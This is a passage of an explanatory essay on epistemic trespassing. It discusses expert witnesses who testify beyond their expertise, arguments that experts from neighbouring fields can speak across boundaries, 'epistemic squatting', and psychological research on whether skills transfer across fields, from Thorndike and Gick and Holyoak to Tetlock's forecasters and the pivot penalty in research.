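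Satta concludes that expert witnesses should not make claims outside their expertise if normally only a qualified expert could make such claims in court. In Gerken's second case, a psychologist specialising in colour vision comments, under cross-examination, on how a defendant's troubled social environment affected him. Gerken would have her add that this isn't her field, whereas Satta would have her decline to answer.

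One reason is that jurors listen for hours or days, and it is easier to remember that the court presented someone as an expert than to remember which of their statements came with a disclaimer. Satta cites no experiments on this, but it is plausible. His more original reason is based on the court's rules, which exclude evidence unless it meets the conditions for admission. If a witness says "I'm not an expert on this, but...", opposing counsel ought to object and the judge ought to stop the testimony. If nobody stops it, a juror who knows the rules can take the judge's permission to continue as evidence that the witness is qualified, despite the disclaimer. Letting a television guest carry on doesn't imply this, because television guests don't have to stick to their own fields.

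The Weeks trial offers some support for this. Day admitted that she had not specialised in internal medicine and had no formal training in infectious diseases. This told the jury about as much as a disclaimer would have, and they still convicted Weeks. But nobody knows which witness persuaded them, and it may have been Dowell. Satta says that the court was right to admit Dowell and that he trespassed subtly at most, in that the record doesn't show he had done research on HIV. His "not zero" might have been enough for a jury that had to decide whether spitting could have killed the guard. Weeks might therefore still have been convicted without the testimony of the two clear trespassers.

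Satta also gives moral reasons for a complete ban. The stakes of a trial are high, and misleading jurors shows disrespect for them as people trying to reach a just verdict. Testifying as an expert is a privilege, and trespassers abuse it by getting around the restrictions that other people face. This resembles the abuse of authority that DiPaolo describes, except that a judge has formally granted the authority and the jurors are supposed to take it seriously.

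### What judges, lawyers and jurors should do

The parties to a case pay their expert witnesses, which gives the witnesses a reason to testify beyond their expertise when it helps the client. Ideally experts would police themselves, but because of this incentive, Satta assigns duties to everyone else in the courtroom.

Judges should refuse to admit trespassers as expert witnesses and should stop qualified witnesses from testifying outside their field. They only have to decide whether the witness is an expert on the subject, not whether the testimony is true. Satta thinks they can usually tell from credentials and track record, such as relevant publications and whether other experts rely on the person's work. The worse the trespass, the easier it is to spot. A judge may not know whether a family doctor is the right witness on a rare bowel disease, but can see that a psychologist isn't. Appeals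 courts can correct mistakes, though they give trial judges a lot of leeway.

Litigators shouldn't call trespassers. If the other side calls one, they should object, question the witness closely about the limits of their expertise, and treat the trespass as grounds for appeal. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) describe cross-examination in general as an attempt at higher-order defeat, which undermines testimony by giving people reason to doubt the witness's reliability. A lawyer who gets a surgeon to admit that she has never treated an HIV patient weakens the jury's reasons for believing her, without proving anything about saliva.

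Jurors who recognise a trespasser should count it against both the witness and the side that called them. The witness is less reliable than a real expert, and has shown either poor self-knowledge or a willingness to exaggerate, which casts doubt on the rest of their testimony. Satta adds that a lawyer would normally prefer a real expert, so the use of a trespasser suggests that no real expert would say what the lawyer wanted. That inference is sound when the lawyer's side can afford any expert it wants. But a poor defendant may call a family doctor because specialists charge too much, and jurors who followed Satta's advice would then penalise the defendant for being poor. Satta does worry that courts could set standards so strict that many people can't find a qualified witness.

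Satta is also fairly optimistic about what jurors can do. The Weeks jurors heard each witness's credentials and still convicted, though Satta points out that the judge had misled them by admitting the trespassers as experts. Levy is more pessimistic about novices in general. He argues that when they use such cues to choose between experts, they do something close to trespassing themselves, because it takes expertise to judge, for example, whether one expert's financial interests are more compromising than another's. Satta anticipates this objection and says he is asking an easier question, whether the witness is an expert on the subject at all. Asking that would have exposed Cameron and Day, but the jury also had to choose between Dowell and Pollard, who both specialised in infectious diseases.

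### Disclaimers outside court

Satta accepts that a disclaimer may be a sensible remedy for the meteorologist. It lets viewers hear an informed guess about marine life and tells them not to rely on it too much. But his point about memory applies to television as well as to trials, and a newspaper can leave the disclaimer out of the quotation. Adding one therefore does little for readers if the scientist expects a headline that begins "Nobel laureate says" and leaves the disclaimer out.

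What the disclaimer says also matters. Pauling's readers could have guessed that he wasn't a nutritionist. It would have been more useful to tell them that his advice relied mainly on one trial of children at a skiing school, and that he didn't know whether adults with ordinary lives would get the same benefit. If trespassing is wrong because novices can't check what they hear, a good disclaimer should give them some of what they need to check it. Saying only "I'm no expert, but" before a confident prediction leaves them almost as dependent on the speaker as they would be with no disclaimer.

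The meteorologist could also report what marine biologists have found and attribute the claim to them. Satta doesn't count accepting someone else's testimony as trespassing, because the person isn't relying on their own judgment. The meteorologist would still need to know which biologists to trust, but her viewers would know where the claim came from.

Some jobs outside court imply expertise, just as the witness stand does. Even if Atlas had opened every briefing by saying that he was not an expert on infectious disease, listeners could still have wondered why the president had chosen him to advise on one. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* makes a similar complaint about the Canadian task force that issues advice on breast screening. Kidney specialists chaired its breast screening panel in 2011 and 2018, and the panel had no radiologist, breast surgeon or oncologist. One could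 argue in the panel's defense that judging screening trials mostly takes skill in medical statistics, and that specialists who earn their living from screening have a stake in the answer. But if the members did lack the necessary expertise, admitting it in the guideline would not have helped much, because doctors follow guidelines on the assumption that the panel was competent.

### When nobody is misled

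DiPaolo speaks of neglecting novices' vulnerabilities, and people can be negligent without causing harm. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road still risks other people's lives. Similarly, a trespasser who addresses the public without checking their own competence takes a risk with the audience, even if the audience turns out to be sceptical. On this reading, Seitz would have done wrong even if everyone who received his letter had thrown it away, though on another reading he would not have, since he would have misled nobody. The size of the risk depends on how readily people defer to experts outside their field. The same reasoning covers trespassers who turn out to be right, because their listeners were lucky.

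DiPaolo's account applies less well to a trespasser who tells nobody. A retired physicist who privately becomes certain, after reading two articles, that economists are wrong about inflation has not used his authority to persuade anyone. DiPaolo's account gives no obvious reason to criticise him, but Ballantyne's does, at least if the physicist realises how little economics he knows. The two accounts are compatible, and it seems best to keep both, because Ballantyne's explains why the physicist should be less sure and DiPaolo's explains why it would be worse if he shared his view on television.

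The social account also implies that trespassing should matter less among people who can check each other's claims. In *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023), Gerken considers scientists who speak to project colleagues about matters outside their own specialty. He argues that this can seriously hamper their work, but doesn't always, and may even benefit it. If a statistician on a drug trial suggests a biological explanation for an odd result, a biologist on the team can say at once whether it makes sense.

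## The argument that experts should often cross into other fields

In 2022 the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson argued that "trespassing" is the wrong word for most of what happens when experts comment on each other's fields. He said they usually do so as colleagues, like a statistician and a biologist who run a drug trial together. Watson agrees with Ballantyne about Pauling, but he thinks Ballantyne treats fields like ranches in a western, where a stranger is considered a threat until he explains himself. Watson prefers to compare them to neighbouring farms, where someone who walks over from next door has probably come to warn about a pest.

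### Neighbouring fields

Watson's main example is a haematologist (a specialist in blood) who is in charge of a cancer patient and asks an oncologist for advice. The oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant. The haematologist knows that transplant patients have to be well nourished and that this patient has a condition that stops the body from absorbing food, so she decides against the transplant. Watson thinks she was right to overrule the oncologist, even though she isn't an expert on cancer.

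She also doesn't need any of the defences Ballantyne examines. She can accept that oncology is relevant, that her own evidence doesn't settle the matter, and that her skill with blood diseases may not make her good at treating tumours. She bases her judgment on the general medical knowledge both doctors share, and on knowing more than the oncologist about the rest of this patient's health.

Ballantyne could reply that the doctor in charge never left her field. He defines fields by their questions, and she doesn't dispute the oncologist's answer about what works best against the cancer. Whether this patient could get through the treatment is a question for her. If she had said that transplants don't work on that type of cancer, she might well have been trespassing. She should probably also ring the oncologist before overruling him, a step Ballantyne would call an easement. Doctors can sometimes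 feed such patients through a vein, and he may have been counting on that.

The other case is a family doctor who tells patients that there is no evidence that vaccines cause autism. She isn't a virologist or an epidemiologist, and reading the published studies wouldn't make her one. Yet it would be odd to say she should keep quiet, since reassuring patients about vaccines is part of her job. Watson argues that her medical training lets her follow the research and, more importantly, tells her whom to trust about it. Nearly all the experts in the neighbouring fields say the vaccines are safe, so she can tell her patients that with authority.

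This is a good defence of the doctor, but it depends heavily on the agreement among those experts. A second family doctor with the same training might read the same studies and warn her patients against the vaccine. Her field overlaps with immunology as much as her colleague's does, but she can't appeal to the immunologists' agreement because she is rejecting it. The first doctor is mostly passing on what specialists have found, which Satta doesn't count as trespassing.

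Watson's general rule is that experts have authority in another field to the extent that competence in their own field amounts to competence on the problem at hand. This happens when the fields overlap or one lies inside the other. An estate agent who has watched hundreds of sales knows a fair amount about mortgages, so a lender shouldn't dismiss her if she says the documents contain a mistake. A hospital's lawyer can explain the criteria for brain death, because she helps write the policies that contain them, but she would be trespassing if she recommended a sedative.

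He calls a crossing "epistemic neighborliness" when it is justified and happens through "established structures of trust". Usually the experts share a project. They may know one another's work well, as the agent and the lender do, or only one another's roles, as the plumbers and electricians on a skyscraper do. An electrician may know very little about plumbing, but the builders need her to speak up if a pipe is about to run through her wiring.

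People can also be too reluctant to cross into other fields. Watson sometimes asks a second doctor for an independent review of a colleague's treatment plan, and too often the doctor approves it out of trust in the colleague, which leaves the patient without the check the review was supposed to provide. Watson also cites studies in which better teamwork cut medical errors by around a fifth, but these studies measured whole teams, so they don't show how often a specialist who overrules another is right.

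Watson's rule is hard to apply because the overlap between two fields is hard to judge. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist, published a fraudulent paper that linked the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella to autism. Watson grants that gastroenterology probably overlaps somewhat with immunology, but he still calls Wakefield a clear trespasser, because Wakefield used his standing as a physician to speak as if he were a research immunologist. That seems right, but Wakefield could have answered that his paper was about children's bowels, which fall within gastroenterology. Scott Atlas, the neuroradiologist who advised on Covid-19, also shared a general medical training with specialists in infection. If that training counted as enough overlap, Watson's rule would excuse some of the worst cases of trespassing.

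Watson recommends that listeners consult a "council of trust", a group of experts from different but neighbouring fields who are free to disagree. A parent worried by Wakefield's paper in 1999 could have asked a medical researcher, who would have said that it was only one study. An immunologist could have added that Wakefield objected only to the combined vaccine, and that vaccines weren't his specialty. But Watson admits that people tend to choose advisers who share their biases, and that a council helps much less when the problem is new and the experts are unsure.

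In most of Watson's examples, the neighbour is advising someone who knows the field better and can correct her mistakes. Ballantyne has little reason to object to that, and Watson says his own rule about overlap is consistent with Ballantyne's view. They still disagree about the burden of proof, since Watson would start by welcoming an outsider and Ballantyne would start by being suspicious. The better starting point seems to depend on the setting. A colleague who speaks up at a hospital meeting is probably there because she knows something useful, and someone will correct her if she doesn't, whereas a scientist who comments on another field on television may have been invited for his fame, and the audience can't correct him.

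### Knowing how to defer

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, offer trespassers a more limited defence. They think that people who judge a question outside their field have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. This is plausible, since many sciences share the same statistical methods and anyone with a library card can read much of the research. But Levy and Varley think that, to be justified, a trespasser must also know how, and to whom, to defer.

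By deference they mean taking experts' opinions and "the shape of debates" very seriously when thinking a question through, and being suitably cautious about dissent. Someone can defer in this sense and still disagree. In an earlier paper with Julian Savulescu, Levy uses the word more strictly, to mean accepting a claim largely because someone else has made it. A trespasser who defers in this stricter sense has no independent opinion to defend.

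Suppose a skilled statistician reads every published trial of a drug and correctly identifies a serious mistake in the largest one. She may not know that specialists stopped relying on that trial years ago, or that a researcher whose criticisms she finds persuasive has a reputation for carelessness. A specialist would know such things without looking them up. Levy and Varley call this sense of a field its "guardrails". They think it is mostly know-how gained from long experience, and that trespassers almost always lack it. Experience in other fields may not help much because, as Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the right pattern of deference differs from field to field.

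Levy and Varley's view therefore helps trespassers less than it first seems to, because on that view they often have the skills and evidence but almost never the know-how they also need. Ballantyne could go further and count this know-how among the skills for weighing a field's evidence. In that case the statistician lacks a relevant skill, and the defence is no more available than Ballantyne thought. The dispute would then be partly about words, though the guardrails still add some practical advice. If Levy and Varley are right, the statistician should spend less time on the papers and more time with the people who wrote them.

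A bolder defender would say that safeguards against trespassing are part of the problem. People who spend decades in a field learn to treat certain questions as closed, including some that should be open. On this view, outsiders are useful partly because they haven't learned to do this. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some significant discoveries would not have happened without trespassers who changed the approach to a problem.

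The usual reply is that people remember the outsiders who succeeded and forget the rest. *Qualifying the praise of outsiders* (2024) argues that many outsiders don't do the work and expect their familiar tools to solve a new set of problems. It adds that most productive work happens inside a shared approach, and that an outside perspective is most valuable once insiders have exhausted that approach. This is reasonable, but an outsider will find it hard to tell whether a field has reached that point, and insiders may be reluctant to admit that it has.

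The discoveries are a strong argument for letting outsiders investigate, which Ballantyne never opposed. An outsider with a new idea can publish it, explain what would test it and ask the specialists what she has missed. To do this, she only needs to think the idea is worth testing. The case is harder when an outsider has done all this, heard the specialists' objections and still thinks the specialists are wrong. Levy and Varley would allow her to dissent if she knew the field well enough to judge how much weight the objections deserve. On Ballantyne's account, someone who knew that much might no longer be a trespasser.

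### Epistemic squatting

Both defences assume that the people in the other field know what they are talking about. The economics writer Noah Smith questions this with the idea of "epistemic squatting", in which a group claims a question as its own without showing that it can answer it. If the supposed experts are squatters, accusing a critic of trespassing only protects them from criticism.

A hypothetical university department predicts revolutions. It has a journal, a professional association and a doctoral programme, but in thirty years nobody has compared its predictions with what happened. A statistician says there is no reason to believe the predictions. She has never studied revolutions, so the department accuses her of trespassing.

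Under Ballantyne's definitions, the department can't win the argument by pointing to its journal, because credentials and social standing don't amount to expertise. His first defence also partly covers the case, since it lets an outsider disregard a field that has nothing useful to contribute to the question. His examples include astrology, fields that contradict a known scientific law, and fields where people win attention by defending "the novel and the bizarre" and are "merely perceived as experts".

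But Ballantyne requires the outsider to have a good reason to think that the field's methods fail. That is easy for astrology, but the statistician has no such evidence about the department, because nobody has ever tested its predictions. The idea of squatting would put the burden on the department to show that its predictions are good. This seems fair, because the department is asking to be believed and has had thirty years to test them.

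The statistician also has to be careful about what she concludes. She can say that nobody has tested the predictions, because testing is her own field. But if she claims that there will be no revolution next year, she needs evidence of her own, because showing that someone else's prediction is unsupported doesn't support hers.

The LessWrong discussion *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* includes the objection that Ballantyne's remarks on astrology convince outsiders only if they already believe that pseudoscience offers nothing useful. An astrologer could dismiss astronomers in much the same way. Ballantyne would presumably answer that the defence requires a good reason, and that he has one while the astrologer doesn't. That answer works for Ballantyne, but it doesn't help a bystander who can't tell which of them is right.

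The bystander might look for someone to certify the experts, but the certifiers are usually other experts in the same field, who will probably share any mistake the whole field makes. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) compares the presidents of professional associations, department chairs and journal editors to priests who decide what is orthodox and what is heresy. Going to a higher authority doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to certify that authority too.

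*From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences* (2023), the inaugural lecture of a theoretical physicist who works on economics and finance, argues that a field's research can lose contact with the world it is supposed to describe, until all that justifies it is "the sheer intellectual investment already made". People who have spent their careers on such research are in a poor position to say it was a waste of time.

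The best way to tell whether a field has real expertise is to find some result that outsiders can check. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of particle physics, which hardly anyone can assess directly. But anyone can see that nuclear reactors work, which is a reason to trust nuclear engineers, who rely on particle physicists. The department of revolutions has produced nothing that outsiders can see working, and nobody who builds anything depends on its results. This test can be unfair to honest fields, however. Philosophy also produces few results that outsiders can check, and when Neil deGrasse Tyson called it useless, he was more or less accusing philosophers of claiming expertise they don't have.

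Tyson's remark points to the best reply from critics of trespassing, which is that accusing a field of squatting is easy, and most tempting to people who haven't read its work. Dawkins saw no special expertise among philosophers of religion, but people who don't know a field's methods often fail to recognize them. If failing to notice a field's achievements were enough reason to dismiss it, the most ignorant trespassers would have the strongest justification.

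Such mistakes can be deadly. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg and the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis both rejected the finding that HIV causes AIDS. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) says that they contributed to the South African president Thabo Mbeki's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women. It argues from this case that policymakers should sometimes exclude people who can talk fluently about a science but whose practical expertise is out of date. AIDS researchers would have passed a fair test for squatting, because trials had already shown that such drugs could reduce the chance of a mother infecting her baby. The idea of squatting can therefore be useful in prompting people to look for that sort of evidence, but it is dangerous if it lets them assume that there isn't any.

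### Questions that nobody has settled

Levy and Savulescu (2020), in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, argue that a scientific consensus deserves trust because people with many kinds of expertise have tried to prove it wrong. They think outsiders should defer on climate science and vaccine safety, which have been tested this way for decades. But some of the people who did the testing came from other fields. Lawyers, economists and even philosophers helped to form the broad agreement on how to respond to climate change. If everyone had stayed in their own field, there would be less reason to defer now.

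Levy and Savulescu wrote in the spring of 2020, when there was no such consensus on how to respond to Covid-19. Distinguished scientists disagreed about lockdowns, and the models behind Sweden's policy made very different predictions from those behind Britain's. An early majority view among epidemiologists might have reflected groupthink, because nobody had had time to test it properly. They conclude that experts in other fields had "an obligation to question" the science while it was unsettled.

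They also point out that whether a lockdown was worth it depended partly on values, which epidemiologists aren't best placed to judge. The British models counted every life equally, whereas many ethicists would count the years of life lost with each death. The choice matters when a disease mostly kills the old and a recession mostly hurts the young. An ethicist who raised this with a minister would have been giving advice within her own field.

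The difficulty is that somebody has to decide whether the science is settled. People who dislike a conclusion tend to think it isn't, and telling an open debate from a settled one takes the know-how that Levy and Varley say outsiders lack. Levy and Savulescu say outsiders shouldn't try to settle disputes between epidemiologists. Yet neither is an epidemiologist, and to show that the question was open they had to discuss fatality rates, excess deaths in Germany and a review of the evidence on social distancing. What they did is much easier to defend because they didn't claim to know the answer, but they still had to make a judgment about the field to say that the question was open.

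Their argument best supports outsiders who investigate and advise. It gives less support to an outsider who announced in April 2020 that lockdowns were a mistake or were obviously right. By Ballantyne's standard, hardly anyone could have been confident either way. Governments still had to choose, and Levy and Savulescu recommend that they rely on their established scientific advisers when there is no consensus.

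A defender of public pronouncements might say, probably with some truth, that testing works better when critics argue with conviction, because a timid objection is easy to ignore. But a critic can press a point hard without claiming to know the final answer. Levy and Savulescu cite an estimate that the recession after 2008 led to more than a quarter of a million extra cancer deaths in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A health economist could have kept demanding that ministers take such deaths into account without saying how many people the virus would kill.

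## How well competence carries from one field to another

Ballantyne expects an expert's skills to transfer poorly to other fields, while Levy and Varley are more optimistic. Psychologists have tested versions of this question for over a century, at first because of a debate about schooling. Around 1900, many educators believed that Latin and mathematics trained the mind as a whole, so a student who learned geometry would reason better about everything else.

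In 1890 the American psychologist William James reported that practice at memorising *Paradise Lost* did nothing for his ability to memorise French poetry. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth found that practice at tasks such as judging the length of lines improved performance on other tasks only a little. Thorndike concluded that improving one ability improves another only as far as the two have parts in common. Practice at addition helps with multiplication, for instance, because multiplying involves adding. By the same reasoning, a tax lawyer should keep much of her competence if she moves into pensions, but less if she moves into murder trials.

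### Hitting a target under water

Charles Judd, another American psychologist, thought people could apply a general principle more widely than Thorndike allowed. In 1908 he described an experiment in which two groups of schoolboys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target isn't where it seems to be. Only one group had learned the theory of refraction, but at first both did about equally well. When Judd reduced the water to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept missing. He didn't report how many boys took part or what they scored.

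Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried a similar experiment in 1941 with 90 boys of about fourteen. They used an air gun because darts tended to bounce off the water. Thirty boys got no explanation, thirty read a short account of refraction, and thirty read the same account with an added sentence about the effect of depth. Each boy shot until he had hit the target three times in a row, first at a depth of six inches and then at two. The boys with no explanation needed 9.1 shots on average to learn to hit the target at six inches, against 8.5 for those with the short account and 7.7 for those with the longer one. At two inches the averages were 6.0, 5.4 and 4.6.

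This experiment is weak evidence of transfer, though Ballantyne cites it as a successful case. All three groups improved by about three shots between the first depth and the second, and the best-informed boys were 1.4 shots ahead of the uninformed ones at both. Judd had claimed that knowing the theory helps people adjust to a change, but here it seems only to have helped the boys aim from the start. Most of the differences were also small enough to be due to chance. Even if the effect was real, the boys used the same gun and the same tub of water throughout, so they were applying their knowledge to two very similar tasks.

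### Noticing that old knowledge applies

In a well-known puzzle, a doctor must use rays to destroy a patient's stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through, and a weaker ray wouldn't harm the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had people first read a story about a general who needs to capture a fortress but can't send his whole army down any one road, so he divides it into small units that attack along several roads at once.

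People who read the story usually solved the medical puzzle if the experimenter hinted that the story might help. Davies (2003), summarizing the experiments, reports that 76% did so in one version. Without the hint, only about 30% typically solve it after reading the story, compared with about 10% of those who never read it. So most people could use what they had just learned, but many didn't think to. Later experimenters found that without a hint, a six-minute gap and a change of setting were enough to eliminate the story's benefit.

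In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint and compared the process to remembering to do something you had planned. Someone who forgets to post a letter on the way to work still knows how to post one. Similarly, an expert in a new field may know a useful method from the old field but have nothing to bring it to mind. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that beginners in statistics or programming often use one example to solve another, but do this much less when the two problems come from different subjects and look different on the surface.

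This result is less discouraging than it first appears, at least for experts who have colleagues, because a colleague who knows the new field can easily give a hint. If a biologist tells a physicist that a problem about cells is really a problem about diffusion, the physicist may be able to solve it. The result is much more discouraging for an expert who works alone.

People sometimes can't use a skill they have in a new setting. In the 1980s, researchers in Brazil bought snacks from five children who worked as street vendors and asked them to work out the prices. The children got 98% of the sums right. When the researchers gave them the same kinds of sums on paper, as plain arithmetic, they got 37% right. On paper, the children tried to follow the methods they had learned at school, which often hindered them.

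Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) calls it negative transfer when experience with one kind of task makes people worse at another. Ballantyne gives the example of schoolchildren who were asked, among ordinary maths problems, how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three quarters gave a number, and one boy explained that he had got 36 by adding, because that was what you did with problems like this. He was using a real skill that had probably earned him good marks before.

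### Near and far

Psychologists call it near transfer when someone uses a skill in a setting much like the one where they learned it, and far transfer when the setting is very different. They have disagreed for a century about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute this mostly to "far" having several meanings. They divide the distance into nine dimensions, three for what people transfer and six for where and when they transfer it.

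The first three concern the skill itself. The skill may be a fixed routine or a general principle. Researchers may look for improvement in speed, in accuracy, or in how people approach a task. People may only have to carry out the skill, or they may also have to remember it unprompted and recognise that it applies, which Gick and Holyoak's participants tended not to do.

The other six describe how the new setting differs from the old one. It can involve a different subject, be in a different place, or come years later. It can have a different purpose, as when someone does a sum in a shop instead of an exam. People may work in a group after learning alone, or have to speak after learning to write. A task can be similar in some of these ways and different in others. When Pauling turned from the structure of proteins to trials of vitamin C, he was still reading scientific papers and writing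 about them. But the subject was new to him, he had trained as a chemist decades earlier, and he was now giving health advice to the public.

Barnett and Ceci conclude that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, that nobody has tested the critical conditions for many of the most important questions, and that it makes no sense to look for a single figure for how much skill carries over. This makes it hard to use the research against trespassers in general. Most of the classic experiments also tested children or students who had learned something minutes earlier, so they can't be used to determine whether an expert's twenty years of practice on thousands of cases leads to a much deeper grasp of the underlying principles or makes old habits harder to drop.

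### Historians outside their period

In *Historical Problem Solving*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight high-school seniors to think aloud while they read documents and looked at pictures about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution. The documents gave patchy, contradictory accounts. Four of the historians considered themselves specialists in American history and four did not, according to a companion article by Wineburg.

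All the historians, whatever period they worked on, asked who had written each document and what that person wanted readers to believe. The students mostly judged the documents by their own experience. Ballantyne reports that the Americanists did better than the other historians, who did better than the students. So much, but not all, of the historians' skill carried over to an unfamiliar period. Marino takes the study to show that historians' skill in interpretation goes beyond the facts they know.

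The historians also seem to have carried over some caution. According to Wineburg, they kept second-guessing themselves and qualifying their conclusions, while the students quickly settled on an interpretation and rarely reconsidered it. This is almost the reverse of the usual picture of the trespasser, who is overconfident because he is used to being right. Perhaps historians are unusual in this, since much of their training teaches them to distrust what they read.

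In a later study, Wineburg gave documents about Abraham Lincoln's views on race to two historians, one who knew the subject in detail and one who didn't. The second was soon confused, but he kept questioning the documents and eventually reached roughly the interpretation that the specialist had started with. His training helped him work out an answer he didn't already know. This fits Ballantyne's distinction between investigating a question and answering it confidently, because the historian was able to investigate the question but would have been wrong to give a firm opinion early on.

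However, the samples were very small, with eight historians in the first study and two in the second, and only the period changed. A historian of medieval France who reads about Lexington is still doing history. The studies did not test how a specialist from another field, such as a chemist, would do.

### Forecasters outside their specialty

The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared specialists and outsiders on a much larger scale. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected about 82,000 probability estimates from them over roughly two decades. He typically asked how likely something, such as a country's defence spending, was to rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts forecast events both in countries they specialised in and in countries they didn't, and Tetlock called them "dilettantes"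 when they forecast outside their specialty.

The specialists were no more accurate than the dilettantes. Both did better than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so some knowledge of politics helped, but beyond a fairly low level, more knowledge seemed to add little. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than all three groups.

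The dilettantes matched the specialists because the specialists did badly, so the result doesn't support trespassing. The dilettantes were also political experts. An expert on the Soviet Union who made a forecast about Canada had moved about as far from their specialty as Wineburg's historians. Tetlock's results don't show how a physicist would have done.

Tetlock also found that more famous experts tended to be less accurate. The experts whom journalists consulted most often were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. He explained this partly by thinking style. People he called hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, were less accurate than foxes, who use many ideas and change their minds. Hedgehogs also make better television guests because they give clear and confident answers. They did worst on long-range forecasts within their own specialties, apparently because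 knowing more made it easier to find support for their big idea.

In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues had thousands of volunteers forecast world events and scored them on the results. The best forecasters mostly stayed good from one year to the next, although the questions covered subjects as different as elections, currencies and wars, and few of the volunteers specialised in any of them. So there seems to be a general skill in forecasting that carries across subjects. It includes habits such as starting from how often similar things have happened before. People practise this skill by making forecasts and finding out whether they were right, and the work that wins a Nobel Prize in chemistry involves very little of that practice.

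Social scientists have since tested their own forecasts in the same way. The Forecasting Collaborative, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, published *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* in 2023. In its first tournament, 86 teams received past data on matters such as political polarisation and life satisfaction, and forecast monthly values for the following year. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. But teams with expertise in the particular subject were more accurate than other teams, an advantage Tetlock had not found among his experts. Interdisciplinary teams were also more accurate, so the results don't simply favour staying in one's own field.

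Specialists can have a big advantage over outsiders only if their field lets people become good at it. Drawing on Tetlock's work, Levy (2023) says in *Too humble for words* that people can develop this skill where events expose wrong predictions quickly and clearly, and where they can isolate causes well enough. A surgeon who nicks an artery knows within seconds, but political forecasts are often too vague to check. Where feedback is that poor, outsiders are at little disadvantage, but neither they nor the specialists have much reason to be confident.

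### Researchers who change subject

Researchers often change subject, and publication records let us study very many who have done so. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far millions of papers and patents were from their authors' earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals a new paper cited with those the same author had cited before. Scores ran from 0, for the same mix of journals, to 1, for no overlap.

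Hill and colleagues found that papers had less impact the further they were from an author's earlier work. They counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the most cited 5% from its field and year. The papers furthest from an author's earlier work were less than half as likely to reach that level as the closest ones. The pattern held in nearly every field, for both junior and senior researchers, and has become stronger over the past fifty years. Patents showed a similar pattern.

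Researchers may change subject because their work was already going badly, in which case the move itself wouldn't explain the penalty. To check this, Hill and colleagues looked at researchers who had an outside reason to move. Some had been building on another team's paper when a journal retracted it. Others switched to Covid-19 in 2020, when many researchers wanted to help with the pandemic. Covid papers were generally cited a lot, but those by researchers from more distant fields were cited less. So the penalty doesn't seem to come only from struggling researchers looking for something new.

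However, citations measure attention rather than correctness. A newcomer knows fewer people in the field, goes to different conferences and may not use the expected vocabulary, all of which could reduce citations without making the work worse. Conversely, other researchers have cited Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper on vaccines and autism more than a thousand times, mostly to criticise it. Hill and colleagues also found that papers involving larger moves were less likely to progress from preprint to journal publication, and that patents involving larger moves had less success in the market. These findings make it harder to attribute the whole penalty to newcomers being unfamiliar, but neither shows how often the newcomers' conclusions were false.

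The penalty appeared across different kinds of collaboration as well as in solo work. This is a little discouraging for Ballantyne's suggestion that experts should enter other fields with a colleague from that field. But his advice was about whether an answer is reasonable to believe, and a collaborator could improve that a great deal without increasing the paper's citations.

### Outsiders who solve other people's problems

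Some evidence on the other side comes from *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009), which studied InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer a prize for a solution. The study covered 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms, which had usually tried and failed to solve them, in some cases for years. The average prize was about $30,000. Anyone could enter, and the firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

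The outsiders solved 49 of the 166 problems, or about 30%. In one case, a firm's toxicologists and outside consultants couldn't explain the significance of an abnormality that had turned up in their research. A protein crystallographer, who wouldn't normally work on toxicology, solved the problem with methods common in her own field. Another firm wanted a way to deliver an ingredient using a food-grade polymer. Four people, including an aerospace physicist and the owner of a small agricultural business, won prizes for different solutions.

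Jeppesen and Lakhani then asked entrants to rate the problem they had worked on from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it), with 4 marking the boundary. The further a problem was from someone's own field, the more likely that person was to win. This is the study's best-known result, but it is less solid than the anecdotes. It relies on 320 survey respondents, only 39 of whom had won. The estimated increase was 3.3% for each step on the scale, with a margin of error about as big as the effect. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out the 36 people who had worked in teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

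Most entrants weren't very far from their own field either. Their average rating was 2.9, which is inside the field but not at its centre. People who looked at a problem and decided they knew nothing useful about it presumably never entered, as Jeppesen and Lakhani acknowledge. They suspect success would fall again at greater distances, and they warn against concluding that firms should hand problems to people from vastly different fields. The firms may also have preferred unusual solutions because they had already tried the usual ones.

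Nearly three quarters of the winners said that their solution relied at least partly on one that they or someone else had already developed. Much of what carried over was therefore a finished method that someone only had to recognise as suitable. Many of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed at this step, but InnoCentive gets round the difficulty by showing each problem to many people. About 240 people read the full description of an average problem, and only one of them has to notice that it resembles something they have done before.

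### When failures don't count

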